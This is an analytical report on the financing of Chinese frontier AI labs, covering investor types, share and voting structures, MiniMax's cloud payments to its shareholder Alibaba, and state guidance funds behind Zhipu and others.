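# Who Funds China's Frontier AI Labs, and How It Affects Model Releases and Safety

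## The labs, the kinds of investor and how money becomes influence

China's frontier AI labs are companies, or departments of larger companies, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the level of the best available. The work requires many specialised chips and expensive staff, and it costs most independent labs far more than they earn. Zhipu, one of the best known, had revenue of CNY724 million in 2025 and spent CNY3.18 billion on research and development (可, 2026, *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口*). The labs cover the gap with money from internet companies, public funds, state-owned companies, venture funds and stock market investors. DeepSeek relied on the profits of a hedge fund until 2026.

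Who funds a lab could affect whether it publishes its model's weights and how much effort it spends on safety, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. Weights are a model's numerical parameters. If a lab publishes them, the model has "open weights" and anyone can download and run it, though the licence may still restrict its use. A cloud company may like free models that bring customers to its servers, while a shareholder waiting for subscription revenue may not. Whether either preference affects what the lab does depends on the investor's rights and other means of pressure.

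### Four independent labs and their in-house rivals

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Tang Jie, founded Zhipu in 2019. The company now goes by Z.ai (Yicai Global, *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*) and sells access to its GLM language models. In July 2026, Tang told staff that Zhipu would not make short-term commercial returns its main focus.

Yan Junjie, formerly of the computer-vision company SenseTime, started MiniMax around the beginning of 2022. The company makes text and video models and consumer apps. Its newest flagship model, M4, came out on 3 December 2026 and ranked first among Chinese open models on 27 of the 30 tests MiniMax published. However, 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported that M4 still trailed the best closed foreign models.

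Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. He had studied AI at Carnegie Mellon University, according to China Money Network. The company makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Kimi K3, released with open weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was also founded in 2023. Liang Wenfeng spun it out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. Its R1 reasoning model made it famous worldwide in January 2025. It took outside money for the first time in June 2026 and again in the autumn.

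The large internet companies have their own labs. Alibaba's makes the Qwen models, Tencent's makes Hunyuan, and ByteDance's, called Seed, makes the models behind the Doubao chatbot. These labs have no outside shareholders because each parent company pays for its lab out of its other business. They compete with the independent labs. *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) cites an analyst note from the bank Jefferies that put Alibaba's Qwen4-Max among the top Chinese models, along with MiniMax's M4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

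The table gives the position of the four independent labs in late 2026.

| Lab | Legal status | Latest valuation | Main kinds of investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Roughly HK$150 billion (US$19 billion), 20 November | Founders, state funds, platform companies, venture funds, public shareholders |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | HK$61.8 billion (US$7.9 billion), 7 December | Founder, platform companies, venture funds, public shareholders |
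| Moonshot | Private; reportedly filed for a Hong Kong listing in September 2026 | US$50 billion, early October | Founder, platform companies, venture funds, a state-owned company |
| DeepSeek | Private | CNY615.5 billion (US$91.7 billion), 20 November | Founder, platform companies, state-owned companies, manufacturers, venture funds |

The figures for the two listed labs go out of date within days. Zhipu was worth HK$52.8 billion when it listed on 8 January, and its shares reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, according to 东方财富网's *不到半年暴涨18倍！智谱市值破10000亿港元！* (2026). That took its market value past HK$1 trillion, a rise that Feng linked to its new model in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). On the morning of 20 November the price was HK$323.60, 89% below the peak, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). The valuation in the table is an estimate that multiplies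 that price by the roughly 466 million shares implied by Zhipu's market value in July. The share price has swung by double digits since that morning.

MiniMax has had an even rougher year. Its shares fell from a high of HK$1,330 in March to a low of HK$87.40 on 25 November (证券时报, *MiniMax股价冲高回落*). Twelve days later, after the M4 launch, they had doubled to HK$175.20 (伊, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*), still 87% below the March high.

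Private valuations look steadier, mostly because nobody trades the shares every day. In early October, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) described the funding round that valued Moonshot at US$50 billion. Zhipu's shares fell by nearly three-quarters between 1 September, when they traded at HK$1,230, and 20 November, so a buyer pricing Moonshot in December might well have offered less. Moonshot's planned listing in early 2027 would test its valuation. Because private valuations can go out of date in this way, it would be rash to conclude from the table that DeepSeek is worth more than eleven times as much as MiniMax.

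### Kinds of investor

Investors differ in whose money they use, what they want besides a return, and how long they can wait.

- A platform company runs large consumer internet services and often a cloud business, and invests in other firms as well. Alibaba and Tencent are the main examples. A platform company may want a lab as a cloud customer or as a supplier of models for its apps.
- A state fund invests public money. The common Chinese form is the government guidance fund, which a central or local government sets up to draw in private capital and steer it towards industries that the government favours.
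- A state-owned company, such as the telecoms operator China Mobile, is a business under state control. It invests from its own accounts and may also buy or resell what the lab makes.
- A venture fund pools money from institutions and wealthy people, buys stakes in young companies and has to pay its backers back, usually within about ten years. It therefore needs each company to list or find a buyer. IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China, both hold shares in Moonshot.
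- A foreign sovereign fund invests the wealth of another state. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which bought shares in MiniMax's listing, is one.
- A public shareholder buys shares on a stock exchange, has no private contract with the company and can sell on any trading day.
- A founder or parent company pays out of personal wealth or the profits of another business. Liang put about CNY20 billion of his own money into DeepSeek's June round, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

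Some investors do not fit these categories well. DeepSeek's second group of outside investors includes the battery maker CATL, the appliance maker Midea and the car maker Geely, which are neither platforms nor state-owned and presumably want AI for their own products and factories. It also includes an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed brokerage that invests much as a private financial firm would. A label such as "state money" can therefore cover both a city government with an industrial plan and a broker looking for a profit.

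### Owning shares and holding votes

News reports usually give a round's size and a "post-money valuation", the value put on the company including the new money. An investor's stake is its payment divided by that valuation. For example, if a founder and new investors agree that a hypothetical lab is worth CNY40 billion, and the investors pay CNY10 billion for new shares, the post-money valuation is CNY50 billion and the investors' stake is 10/50, or 20%. A common mistake is to divide by the CNY40 billion from before the deal, which gives 25%. The other shareholders' stakes each shrink by a fifth, so a founder who owned 60% would now own 48%.

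With one vote per share, this founder has lost the majority. Many technology companies avoid that with weighted voting rights, which give the founder's shares extra votes. If each carries ten votes, the maximum that Hong Kong allows, the founder has 480 votes to the other shareholders' 52, or about 90%. The investors who bought a fifth of the company hold under 4% of the votes. MiniMax has such a structure, which the Hong Kong exchange marks with the "W" in its stock name, MINIMAX-W.

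An investment vehicle also separates money from votes. It is a partnership that pools several investors' money and holds one stake for all of them, and its manager normally casts the votes. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported from registry records that DeepSeek's second-round investors hold 17.3% of the lab through a single partnership. Tencent's affiliates put in about 9.6% of that round's money, which gives them an indirect stake of under 2% in DeepSeek, on top of whatever Tencent bought in June.

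Post-money valuations also tend to overstate a company's worth, because they apply the price of the newest shares to every share even though the newest ones often come with protections that older ones lack. One such protection is a redemption right, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares, often with interest, if it misses a target such as listing by a set date.

### Six ways to influence a lab

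Investors can influence a lab in six ways. Voting is the most visible, but it may be among the weakest for a minority investor in a founder-run lab.

1. Votes and board seats. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for a merger, a capital increase or a change to the company's articles, so anyone with more than a third can block these. Smaller investors can negotiate vetoes by contract. A board seat adds early knowledge of the lab's plans, which is valuable to an investor that also competes with it.

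2. The next round of money. A lab that spends several times its revenue will need to raise funds again, and an existing backer that stays away sends a bad signal to everyone else. The pressure depends on how many others are waiting. DeepSeek reportedly doubled the target for its second round, from CNY50 billion to about CNY100 billion, because so many investors wanted in. No single one of them could have threatened much by leaving.

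3. Supply of computing power. An investor that owns data centres can offer a lab capacity, priority or a discount, and can withhold them. Chips are scarce in China, and US export rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 further restricted remote access to advanced ones. Demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's capacity within weeks of release. Alibaba, a shareholder in both Moonshot and MiniMax, sells cloud computing and designs chips, and M4 runs on one of them as well as on Huawei's.

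4. Purchases as a customer. A shareholder that also buys the lab's services can ask for features, private installations or exclusivity. This works best when a few large contracts make up most of the revenue. At Zhipu, sales through its open platform grew by 293% in 2025, much faster than its older business of installing models for companies, and a broader customer base should weaken any one buyer's hold. Customers can have this influence without owning a share: Moonshot has discussed revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi on their clouds.

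5. Control of the exit. Early investors get their money back when the lab lists or someone buys it, and contracts often give them a say over when that happens. A redemption right can force the pace. After a listing the pressure comes from selling. The end of a ban on sales by early holders was among the causes that 证券时报 gave for MiniMax's fall.

6. Links to regulators. A Chinese lab must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator and clear an overseas listing with the securities regulator. A state investor may be able to smooth such approvals, or a lab may believe that it can, which has much the same effect. The authorities do not need shares for this. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company before it could apply to list, as The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported.

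An investor may have several of these means of influence and use none of them. The best evidence of influence would be a lab changing a decision after an investor pressed it to, but such cases rarely become public. The alternative, comparing labs with different backers, gives weaker evidence because the comparison includes only four independent labs, which differ in many ways besides their funding.

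### How good the sources are

Stock exchange filings are the most reliable evidence. Directors are legally responsible for a prospectus, auditors check the annual accounts, and a listed company has to disclose its large shareholders and its major dealings with them. Only Zhipu and MiniMax publish such documents. Moonshot's application is confidential, so its shareholder list and contracts are not yet public.

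The next source is company registry records, which are official and list shareholders and their stakes but omit the contracts that would reveal vetoes, redemption rights or promises to buy computing power. They may also omit the price investors paid. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about CNY16.5 million to CNY19.9 million in its second round, which fits a stake of about 17% for the new investors, but the filing did not include the sum they paid. Press reports put it at about CNY105.5 billion, and dividing that by 17.3% gives some CNY610 billion, close to the valuation that Yicai Global published. The stake is therefore well documented, but the valuation is probably only as reliable as the reports of the round's size.

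Much of the rest comes from people whom reporters do not name. One such person gave Jiang's figure for DeepSeek after its June round, about CNY400 billion. These accounts are often right about the rough size of a deal but less reliable about who is investing. Before that round closed, a state semiconductor fund was rumored to be leading it, but the largest backer turned out to be Liang himself. Several articles can also rely on the same source. The Information's news of Moonshot's filing came through the Chinese outlet LatePost, so other articles that trace back to LatePost would not independently confirm it.

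## Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders, cloud suppliers and rivals

Alibaba and Tencent own stakes in Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, and Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek. Both companies also rent out computing power and train their own models, so a lab may be buying computing power from a shareholder it competes with. Alibaba had the largest share of China's cloud market in 2024, at about 22%, compared with about 13% for Tencent.

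Alibaba owns more than a tenth of MiniMax, a large enough stake that the Hong Kong exchange treats regular business between the two as "continuing connected transactions", which MiniMax has to disclose and cap.

### Stakes in the three labs

Alibaba's largest known stake was in Moonshot. In 2024 it reportedly held about 36%, paid for partly in cloud credit. With one vote per share, that would normally be enough to block major decisions. But the figure is two years old, and Moonshot has since sold shares to other investors. In a hypothetical case, five rounds that each sold a tenth of the enlarged company would reduce 36% to about 21% if Alibaba bought none of the new shares. Moonshot has not published Alibaba's current stake or Tencent's, or whether Yang Zhilin's shares carry extra votes. A listing prospectus should disclose the stakes and voting rights.

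Zhipu's platform shareholders are Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan compete with one another in several businesses, so they seem unlikely to act as a bloc.

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax fell from 15.66% in June 2024 to 15.04% a year later, 13.66% shortly before the January 2026 listing and 11.36% on 21 August 2026. It shrank because MiniMax issued many new shares to others, most recently in its July fundraising. Alibaba's own holding grew from 38.2 million shares before the listing to 39.7 million in August. Tencent held 2.58% before the listing. There is no later figure because Hong Kong requires shareholders to disclose their holdings only from 5%.

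Alibaba probably paid about US$400 million for its 38.2 million shares in MiniMax, based on the price of US$10.46 a share in a round that MiniMax signed in March 2024. The round's post-money valuation of US$2.55 billion supports this estimate. It implies about 244 million shares in total, of which 38.2 million is 15.66%, exactly the stake that Alibaba held in June 2024. At that price, Alibaba would have supplied about 60% of the round, and more than twice what MiniMax spent on research and development in all of 2024.

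### Paying for shares with computing

Alibaba paid Moonshot partly in cloud credit, which is a right to use the investor's servers up to a stated value. Suppose a platform company buys US$100 million of a lab's shares and pays half in credit. The lab receives US$50 million in cash and US$50 million of computing at the platform's list price. If supplying that computing costs the platform only US$30 million, it gets a US$100 million stake for US$80 million. If the lab could have rented the same capacity elsewhere for US$40 million, it has received only US$90 million of value. News reports would still put the round at US$100 million, and the valuation would be based on that figure too.

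Credit also ties the lab to one supplier until the credit runs out, and by then the lab's engineers have fitted their software to that supplier's machines. But a lab that cannot find enough chips at any price may prefer credit to cash if the credit guarantees capacity. Whether Moonshot got a good deal depends on terms that neither company has published.

### Many shares, few votes

MiniMax's ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class carries ten. Yan Junjie, the founder, holds most of that class, and his co-founder, Yun Yeyi, holds the rest.

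Let *b* be the fraction of a company's shares that carry ten votes each, while the rest carry one. If there are *N* shares, the total number of votes is (1 − *b*)*N* + 10*bN* = (1 + 9*b*)*N*. An investor who owns a fraction *s* of the company in ordinary shares therefore has *s*/(1 + 9*b*) of the votes.

Before MiniMax's listing, Alibaba held 13.66% of the shares but 3.64% of the votes, because its shares carried one vote each while some others carried ten. The average share therefore carried 3.75 votes (13.66 / 3.64), so about 31% of all shares should have carried ten. *Share Capital*, a chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus, confirms this estimate, listing 85.8 million ten-vote shares out of 280.1 million, or 30.6%.

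By August 2026 the ten-vote shares had fallen to 81.1 million out of 349.2 million, or 23.2%. That lowered the average to 3.09 votes per share, so Alibaba's 11.36% of the shares gave it about 3.7% of the votes. Alibaba's stake had fallen by more than two percentage points, but its voting power stayed the same or rose slightly because all the new shares were ordinary ones, which diluted the founders' votes more than Alibaba's.

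| Shareholder | Shares before listing | Votes before listing | Shares, August 2026 | Votes, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan Junjie | 28.2% | 74.9% | 22.65% | 69.1% |
| Alibaba | 13.66% | 3.64% | 11.36% | 3.7% |
| Tencent | 2.58% | 0.69% | Below 5% | Not disclosed |

Five matters are still decided at one vote per share, as Hong Kong's rules require:

- changes to the company's memorandum and articles
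- changes to the rights of any class of shares
- the appointment or removal of independent non-executive directors
- the appointment or removal of the auditors
- voluntary liquidation

Alibaba's 11.36% counts in full on these five matters, but it is only about half of Yan's 22.65%. None of the five covers research budgets, model releases or the choice of cloud supplier.

Chen Yingjie, who runs Alibaba's strategic investment department, is one of MiniMax's nine directors. MiniMax's investors had redemption rights and contractual rights to appoint directors and receive information, but these ended when the company listed. Chen is neither an executive nor an independent director, and electing such directors is not one of the five reserved matters, so Yan's votes would decide whether Chen stays.

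The seat probably matters more for what Alibaba learns from it than for Chen's single vote. MiniMax declared in August that no director or close associate had an interest in a competing business, even though Chen works for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The declaration apparently does not cover a director's employer, so it gives little assurance that a competitor won't learn MiniMax's plans. MiniMax did tell prospective investors before the listing that Alibaba had no part in its daily operations or management.

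### What MiniMax pays Alibaba Cloud

The sums come from MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular sent to shareholders on 26 August. The revenue figure in the last row of the table comes from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Paid to Alibaba Cloud | MiniMax's revenue | Payments relative to revenue |
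| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | US$3.1 million | US$3.5 million | About 90% |
| 2024 | US$10.0 million | US$30.5 million | 33% |
| 2025 | US$75.9 million | US$79.0 million | 96% |
| First half of 2026 | US$75.6 million | US$116.6 million | 65% |

MiniMax did not earn enough to pay these bills. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was US$20.8 million, just over a quarter of what it paid Alibaba Cloud in the same period. Money from investors, including Alibaba, covers the difference.

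MiniMax's payments to Alibaba Cloud equalled about 4% of its research and development spending in 2023, 5% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, that research spending rose by US$63.8 million, while the Alibaba bill rose by US$65.9 million. If nearly all of the bill counts as research, as MiniMax's directors say they expect for cloud costs, then the rest of its research spending fell slightly. MiniMax most likely moved work to Alibaba from other cloud companies. Before its listing, it similarly said that it had compared several providers and given Alibaba a larger part of its business because of price, technical compatibility and stability.

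The timing only loosely supports the idea that Alibaba's shareholding won it this business. MiniMax was already a customer in 2022, when it spent about US$40,000, and it still bought little in the year Alibaba invested. Its purchases surged a year later, when every Chinese lab wanted more computing. Alibaba's board seat and large stake are unlikely to have hurt its chances, but MiniMax may simply have chosen the country's biggest cloud company once it needed a lot of capacity.

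Alibaba also pays MiniMax, though far less, to use its models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's model. It paid US$341,244 in 2025 and US$501,704 in the first half of 2026, which was 0.4% of MiniMax's revenue. MiniMax paid Alibaba about 150 times as much in that half-year. Buying a lab's services is one of the six ways an investor can influence it, but Alibaba buys too little from MiniMax for this to matter.

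MiniMax expects Alibaba to put MiniMax's speech models into digital media products and its text models into business software. It wants to raise the limit on these sales from US$0.65 million to US$7.5 million for 2026, and to US$33 million for 2028. For the 2026 limit, MiniMax assumes that a new and much larger model will help sales to Alibaba nearly double every month in the second half of the year. Even if they did, MiniMax would still be far more important to Alibaba as a buyer of computing than as a seller of AI.

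### What the new caps mean

When MiniMax listed, it set annual caps on its Alibaba Cloud spending of US$115 million for 2026, US$125 million for 2027 and US$135 million for 2028. An annual cap is the most a listed company may spend with a connected party in one year before it must repeat the disclosure and approval process, and it does not commit MiniMax to buying anything. By the end of June, MiniMax had used 65.7% of the 2026 cap. In August it proposed new caps of US$300 million, US$400 million and US$500 million.

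TechNode added up the caps to get a ceiling of US$1.2 billion over three years, 220% above the old one. The sum is correct, but readers could easily mistake the ceiling for an order. TechNode also reported that the caps had already been raised, but shareholders had not yet voted on them.

Gram Capital, the financial adviser that MiniMax hired to review the deal, reconstructed the 2026 cap by adding two amounts. The first is US$151.2 million, double the US$75.6 million spent in the first half. The second is based on the July fundraising, from which MiniMax plans to spend about US$1.62 billion on computing infrastructure and research by the end of 2027, or US$92.6 million a month over 17.5 months. Gram Capital assumed that Alibaba would receive 30% of this, as in 2025, which comes to US$27.8 million a month, or US$152.9 million for the last five and a half months of 2026. The total is US$304.1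 million, close to the proposed cap.

The 30% is the weak step, because it carries forward a ratio that was 5% only a year earlier. To reach the 2026 cap, MiniMax would have to spend US$224 million with Alibaba in the second half of the year, three times as much as in the first. The caps then rise by 33% in 2027 and 25% in 2028, roughly in line with the 33.8% rise in research spending in 2025. They are therefore a poor forecast of what MiniMax will pay Alibaba, though they are a fair guide to how much it wants to be allowed to spend.

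### Who checks the price and who approves the deal

Hong Kong regulates such contracts because a large shareholder that is also a supplier can gain by overcharging the company. If MiniMax overpaid Alibaba by US$100, Alibaba would gain US$100 as the supplier and lose only about US$11 through its 11.36% stake, while the other shareholders would bear the rest of the loss.

MiniMax pays Alibaba Cloud's standard list prices. Before a new transaction, MiniMax staff compare Alibaba Cloud's offer with those of at least two independent providers on price, delivery and reliability. They repeat the comparison for the main products every six months, and if they find a material difference, senior managers consider whether to renegotiate. The independent directors and the auditors review the contract every year.

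Gram Capital tested these controls by comparing one randomly chosen purchase from each of the first three quarters of 2026 with two similar purchases from other suppliers. In each case Alibaba's terms were no worse. This is somewhat reassuring, but three purchases are a tiny sample of a bill that had passed US$75 million by June, and MiniMax supplied the records. When chips are short, who gets them first also matters to a lab at least as much as price, and a price comparison would not show that.

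The new caps need approval from the board and then from shareholders. Chen abstained from the board vote because of his job at Alibaba, and the other directors backed the caps. MiniMax then called an online shareholders' meeting for 15 September 2026, where Alibaba and the trustee that holds unvested staff shares had to abstain.

Yan did not have to abstain, and the ten-vote shares counted in full because a cloud contract is not a reserved matter. With Alibaba and the trustee excluded, he held about 73% of the eligible votes. If he voted for the caps, as his board recommended, they would pass even if every other shareholder voted against them.

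So the procedure stops Alibaba from approving its own contract, but it does not let outside shareholders veto one that the founder wants. That might be enough to prevent an overpriced contract. Yan would lose more from one than anyone else, because he owns 22.65% of MiniMax and nothing in the circular suggests that he has a stake in Alibaba. Outside shareholders had more say over another item on the agenda, a new authority to issue shares, because Yan could not vote in favour of it.

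### Why fund a competitor

Alibaba could have put the US$400 million into Qwen. Its contracts with MiniMax suggest several reasons for investing in another company's lab instead, though these are inferences from Alibaba's actions.

Cloud demand is the easiest to measure. From 2023 to June 2026, MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud about US$165 million. If it spends up to its proposed cap for 2026, the total will reach US$389 million by the end of the year, almost as much as Alibaba's estimated investment. This is revenue, not profit, since Alibaba has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. But a large part of the investment still comes back as sales, and Alibaba keeps the shares.

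The shares themselves are a hedge, because nobody knows which Chinese lab will have the best model in two years. Of the three top Chinese models in the Jefferies note, Alibaba makes one and has invested in the makers of the other two. If customers leave Qwen for Kimi, Alibaba loses as a developer but gains as a shareholder, and perhaps as a cloud supplier too. The value of the MiniMax stake has been volatile. It rose from a low of about US$440 million to about US$900 million, more than twice its estimated cost, at the early December share price two weeks later.

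Alibaba also learns about the lab's business. Chen sees the board's papers, and a cloud supplier can tell from its bills how fast a lab's training and customer traffic are growing. There is no public evidence that anyone passes this information to the Qwen team. The API contract lets Alibaba use speech models in its own products without building equivalents.

Tencent, by contrast, has spread smaller amounts over more labs. Its 2.58% stake in MiniMax carries only 0.69% of the votes, too few for control, so it is more plausibly a financial bet and a way to stay in touch with the lab. The two companies' overlapping investments may also be partly defensive. If Alibaba were the only platform behind a successful lab, it could ask for exclusive terms, which is harder when Tencent is also a shareholder.

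### Labs that live on a group's budget

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance fund Qwen, Hunyuan and Seed from their profits on shopping, games, advertising and cloud services, and each company's management sets its lab's budget every year.

Reportify's *阿里巴巴-2025 年云栖大会承诺加大投资,拥抱人工智能大模型时代* (2025), a reposted broker's note, reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised to exceed the company's three-year budget of CNY380 billion for AI and cloud computing. That budget is about US$57 billion, or US$19 billion a year, while MiniMax spent US$253 million on research and development in 2025. The comparison overstates Qwen's resources, because most of Alibaba's budget presumably goes on data centres that it also rents to customers, including MiniMax. The Qwen team's share of the budget is not public.

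In-house labs avoid most of the pressure that investors can put on an independent lab, because they have no funding round that could fail, no early investor waiting for a listing and no separate share price. But they are much more exposed than a lab like MiniMax to a change of mind by their parent company's management. Alibaba's management, unlike any shareholder of MiniMax, can move the Qwen team's chips to another department, change what the team works on or merge it into a product group, all without a shareholder vote or circular.

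The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest for the cloud business. Alibaba has to divide a limited supply of chips between Qwen and outside customers, some of which compete with Qwen. Management would favour Qwen if it thought a better in-house model would earn more than renting out the chips, and the outside labs would have trouble telling such a decision from an ordinary shortage.

### Can a supplier control a lab?

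Some people conclude that the cloud companies really run the independent labs, and there is some support for that view. MiniMax warned in its prospectus, as summarised by Gram Capital, that a cloud provider could restrict its access or end the contract, and that it might then face interruptions and extra costs while it looked for another. Its payments to Alibaba in 2025 were equivalent to nearly a third of its research budget. Alibaba depends far less on MiniMax. The proposed cap for 2026 is under 2% of what Alibaba planned to invest in AI and cloud in an average year, so losing MiniMax as a customer would have little effect on it.

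But control should mean that Alibaba could make MiniMax do something against its will, which would require a believable threat to withdraw service. Alibaba owns about US$900 million of MiniMax shares, whose price would fall if it cut MiniMax off, and other AI companies that rent from Alibaba Cloud would notice. MiniMax could also turn to other suppliers. It compares several providers, M4 runs on Huawei's chips as well as Alibaba's, and the July fundraising brought in about US$2 billion that it can spend with any supplier. MiniMax moved business to Alibaba quickly in 2025, which suggests that it could move a good part of it away again, although not quickly in the middle of a training run.

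Moonshot may have been in a weaker position in 2024, when one shareholder held about 36% of the company and had paid for part of that stake with credit usable only on its own servers. By late 2026 Moonshot had many other backers and was talking to three American cloud companies about hosting Kimi.

On this evidence, Alibaba has bargaining power over MiniMax but not control. It can probably influence what MiniMax pays, how soon it gets new capacity and which chips it tunes its models for. There is no sign that it can tell MiniMax what to build. This judgement would change if Alibaba's share of MiniMax's research budget rose well past half, or if export controls left Alibaba and Huawei as the only sources of good chips and Huawei ran short.

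MiniMax has to publish its payments to Alibaba because Alibaba owns at least 10% of it, but this may not last much longer. If MiniMax used all the new share-issuing authority it asked for in September, Alibaba's stake would fall to 9.46%. The caps on these payments, the shareholder votes and the yearly figures would then probably end, even if the payments kept growing.

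## State funds and state-owned companies as investors

Government investment funds supply more than 80% of the money in China's primary market, where unlisted companies sell new stakes, according to *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025). A lab with no state fund among its shareholders may still have state money, because the venture funds that back it often have public investors. State shareholders are also so common that having one shows little by itself about a lab. The terms attached to the money and what the lab did after receiving it are better evidence of influence.

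### How a guidance fund works

Suppose a city wants more AI companies and sets up a CNY10 billion guidance fund. It pays in CNY2 billion from its own budget and seeks the rest from other investors. Most guidance funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their money from outside, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a review of hundreds of Chinese-language documents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Officials call the outside money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks, so the fund could meet its target with hardly any private money. Many funds raise far less than their targets. By early 2020, China's 1,741 guidance funds had raised CNY4.76 trillion, or 43% of their combined target of CNY11 trillion.

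A state fund is usually a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply money and a general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a government agency as the typical general partner, with a veto over investments. Luong and colleagues also found state-owned investment companies and hired professional managers in that role, so one has to check each fund to learn who decides. Many funds invest in other funds, which then choose the companies.

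The city normally requires the fund's manager to invest a multiple of the city's contribution in local companies. This multiple is called the reinvestment ratio. If the ratio is 1.5, the manager must invest CNY3 billion locally in return for the city's CNY2 billion. That is difficult when the best AI labs are in Beijing, but the manager can often count an investment in an outside company that opens a subsidiary in the city.

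Some governments attract other investors to a fund by promising to absorb their losses. If a city with a fifth of a fund made that promise and the fund lost CNY1 billion, the city could lose the whole amount instead of CNY200 million. Officials may also face an investigation for losing public money on a failed start-up, but usually not for missing a successful one. This makes managers cautious and pushes them towards companies that others have already judged safe.

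Finally, the fund has to get its money back, and the partnership agreement sets the period and conditions for this. The fund sells its shares after a listing or privately to another investor, or has the company or its founders buy them back.

### The new rules

China's State Council's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) tried to fix several of these problems. The document, dated 2 January 2025, makes these changes:

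- A new national fund needs the State Council's approval, and a new county fund needs approval from a higher level of government.
- Governments should choose managers by market methods and generally base their fees on money paid in or invested.
- Governments may not set up funds in order to attract companies to their area, and the State Council encourages them to lower or abolish reinvestment ratios.
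- Evaluators should look at a fund's whole life instead of one project or one year, and managers who followed the procedures should be able to escape liability for losses.
- A fund should write its exit conditions into its founding agreement, and where there are none, the sale price should come from a market-based valuation.

A State Council document tells officials not to use administrative means to interfere in state funds' individual investment decisions. Officials may still monitor the direction of investment and appoint observers, and the document also calls for the Communist Party to lead throughout the management of the funds. A fund manager reading both instructions would probably avoid any investment the government might dislike, without anyone having to veto it.

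In January 2026, China issued a national framework that bans government investment funds from buying publicly traded stocks, according to *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026). The framework also calls for local funds to focus on upgrading local industry and on small private technology companies. Separate measures released the same day tie the funds' budgets to evaluation results. The ban presumably prevents a guidance fund that holds Zhipu or MiniMax shares from buying more on the exchange, so its percentage stake will shrink whenever the lab issues new shares.

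The national venture guidance fund, which the central government launched in December 2025, also has little to offer a frontier lab. It is meant to run for 20 years and raise about CNY1 trillion, including money from other investors. But it concentrates on young companies worth no more than CNY500 million, so it may matter more for future labs than for existing ones such as DeepSeek, which is worth over a thousand times that amount.

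### Four kinds of state money

National funds are the largest and the closest to central government policy. The fund known as the Big Fund has raised nearly CNY690 billion in three phases since 2014. It invests in semiconductor companies, so it affects the labs mainly through the supply of Chinese chips. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started in January 2025 with about CNY60 billion, mostly from the Big Fund's third phase. Neither fund is among Zhipu's known backers.

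City and provincial funds are far more numerous, and they compete with each other. A mayor may care more about a company's new local office and the taxes it pays than about national AI strategy. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, a study in the *China Quarterly*, describes how private investors' profit motive, the central government's geopolitical aims and local leaders' careers all affect these funds.

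State-owned companies have businesses of their own to promote. Like Alibaba, the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing and train their own models. China Mobile joined Moonshot's round of more than US$2 billion in May 2026, along with Meituan and the private equity firm CPE. China Money Network did not report how much China Mobile invested. If it had supplied half of US$2 billion at a hypothetical valuation of US$20 billion, it would have received 5% of the company. That stake would be unlikely to let it outvote the founder, but China Mobile could matter more to Moonshot by selling it computing power or helping it reach business customers.

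State-linked financial firms, such as Citic Securities, are the hardest to tell apart from private investors. CPE, which news reports usually describe as private, began as Citic Private Equity. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that "state-backed institutions" joined DeepSeek's autumn round. Those institutions could belong to more than one of these categories.

### Zhipu's public investors

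Zhipu raised just over CNY8.36 billion in eight rounds before its January 2026 listing. The table shows the public investors whose payments are known. The stakes are estimates based on the new shares each investor bought and the total shares just before the listing.

| Investor | Source of the money | Date | Amount (CNY) | Stake before listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | National social security fund | August to December 2024 | 200 million | 1.4% |
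| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | Beijing city | November 2024 | 200 million | 1.2% |
| 5G Fund | Hubei province and a state-owned telecoms group | November 2024 | 90 million | 0.5% |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | Beijing's Haidian district | December 2024 | 500 million | 2.1% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Beijing's Daxing district | December 2024 | 300 million | 1.2% |
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | Tianjin city | December 2024 | 950 million | 3.9% |
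| Zhuhai Huafa | Company owned by Zhuhai city | January to May 2025 | 500 million | 2.1% |
| Chengdu investors | Chengdu city | March 2025 | 300 million | 1.2% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Shanghai's Pudong district | May 2025 | 500 million | 2.1% |
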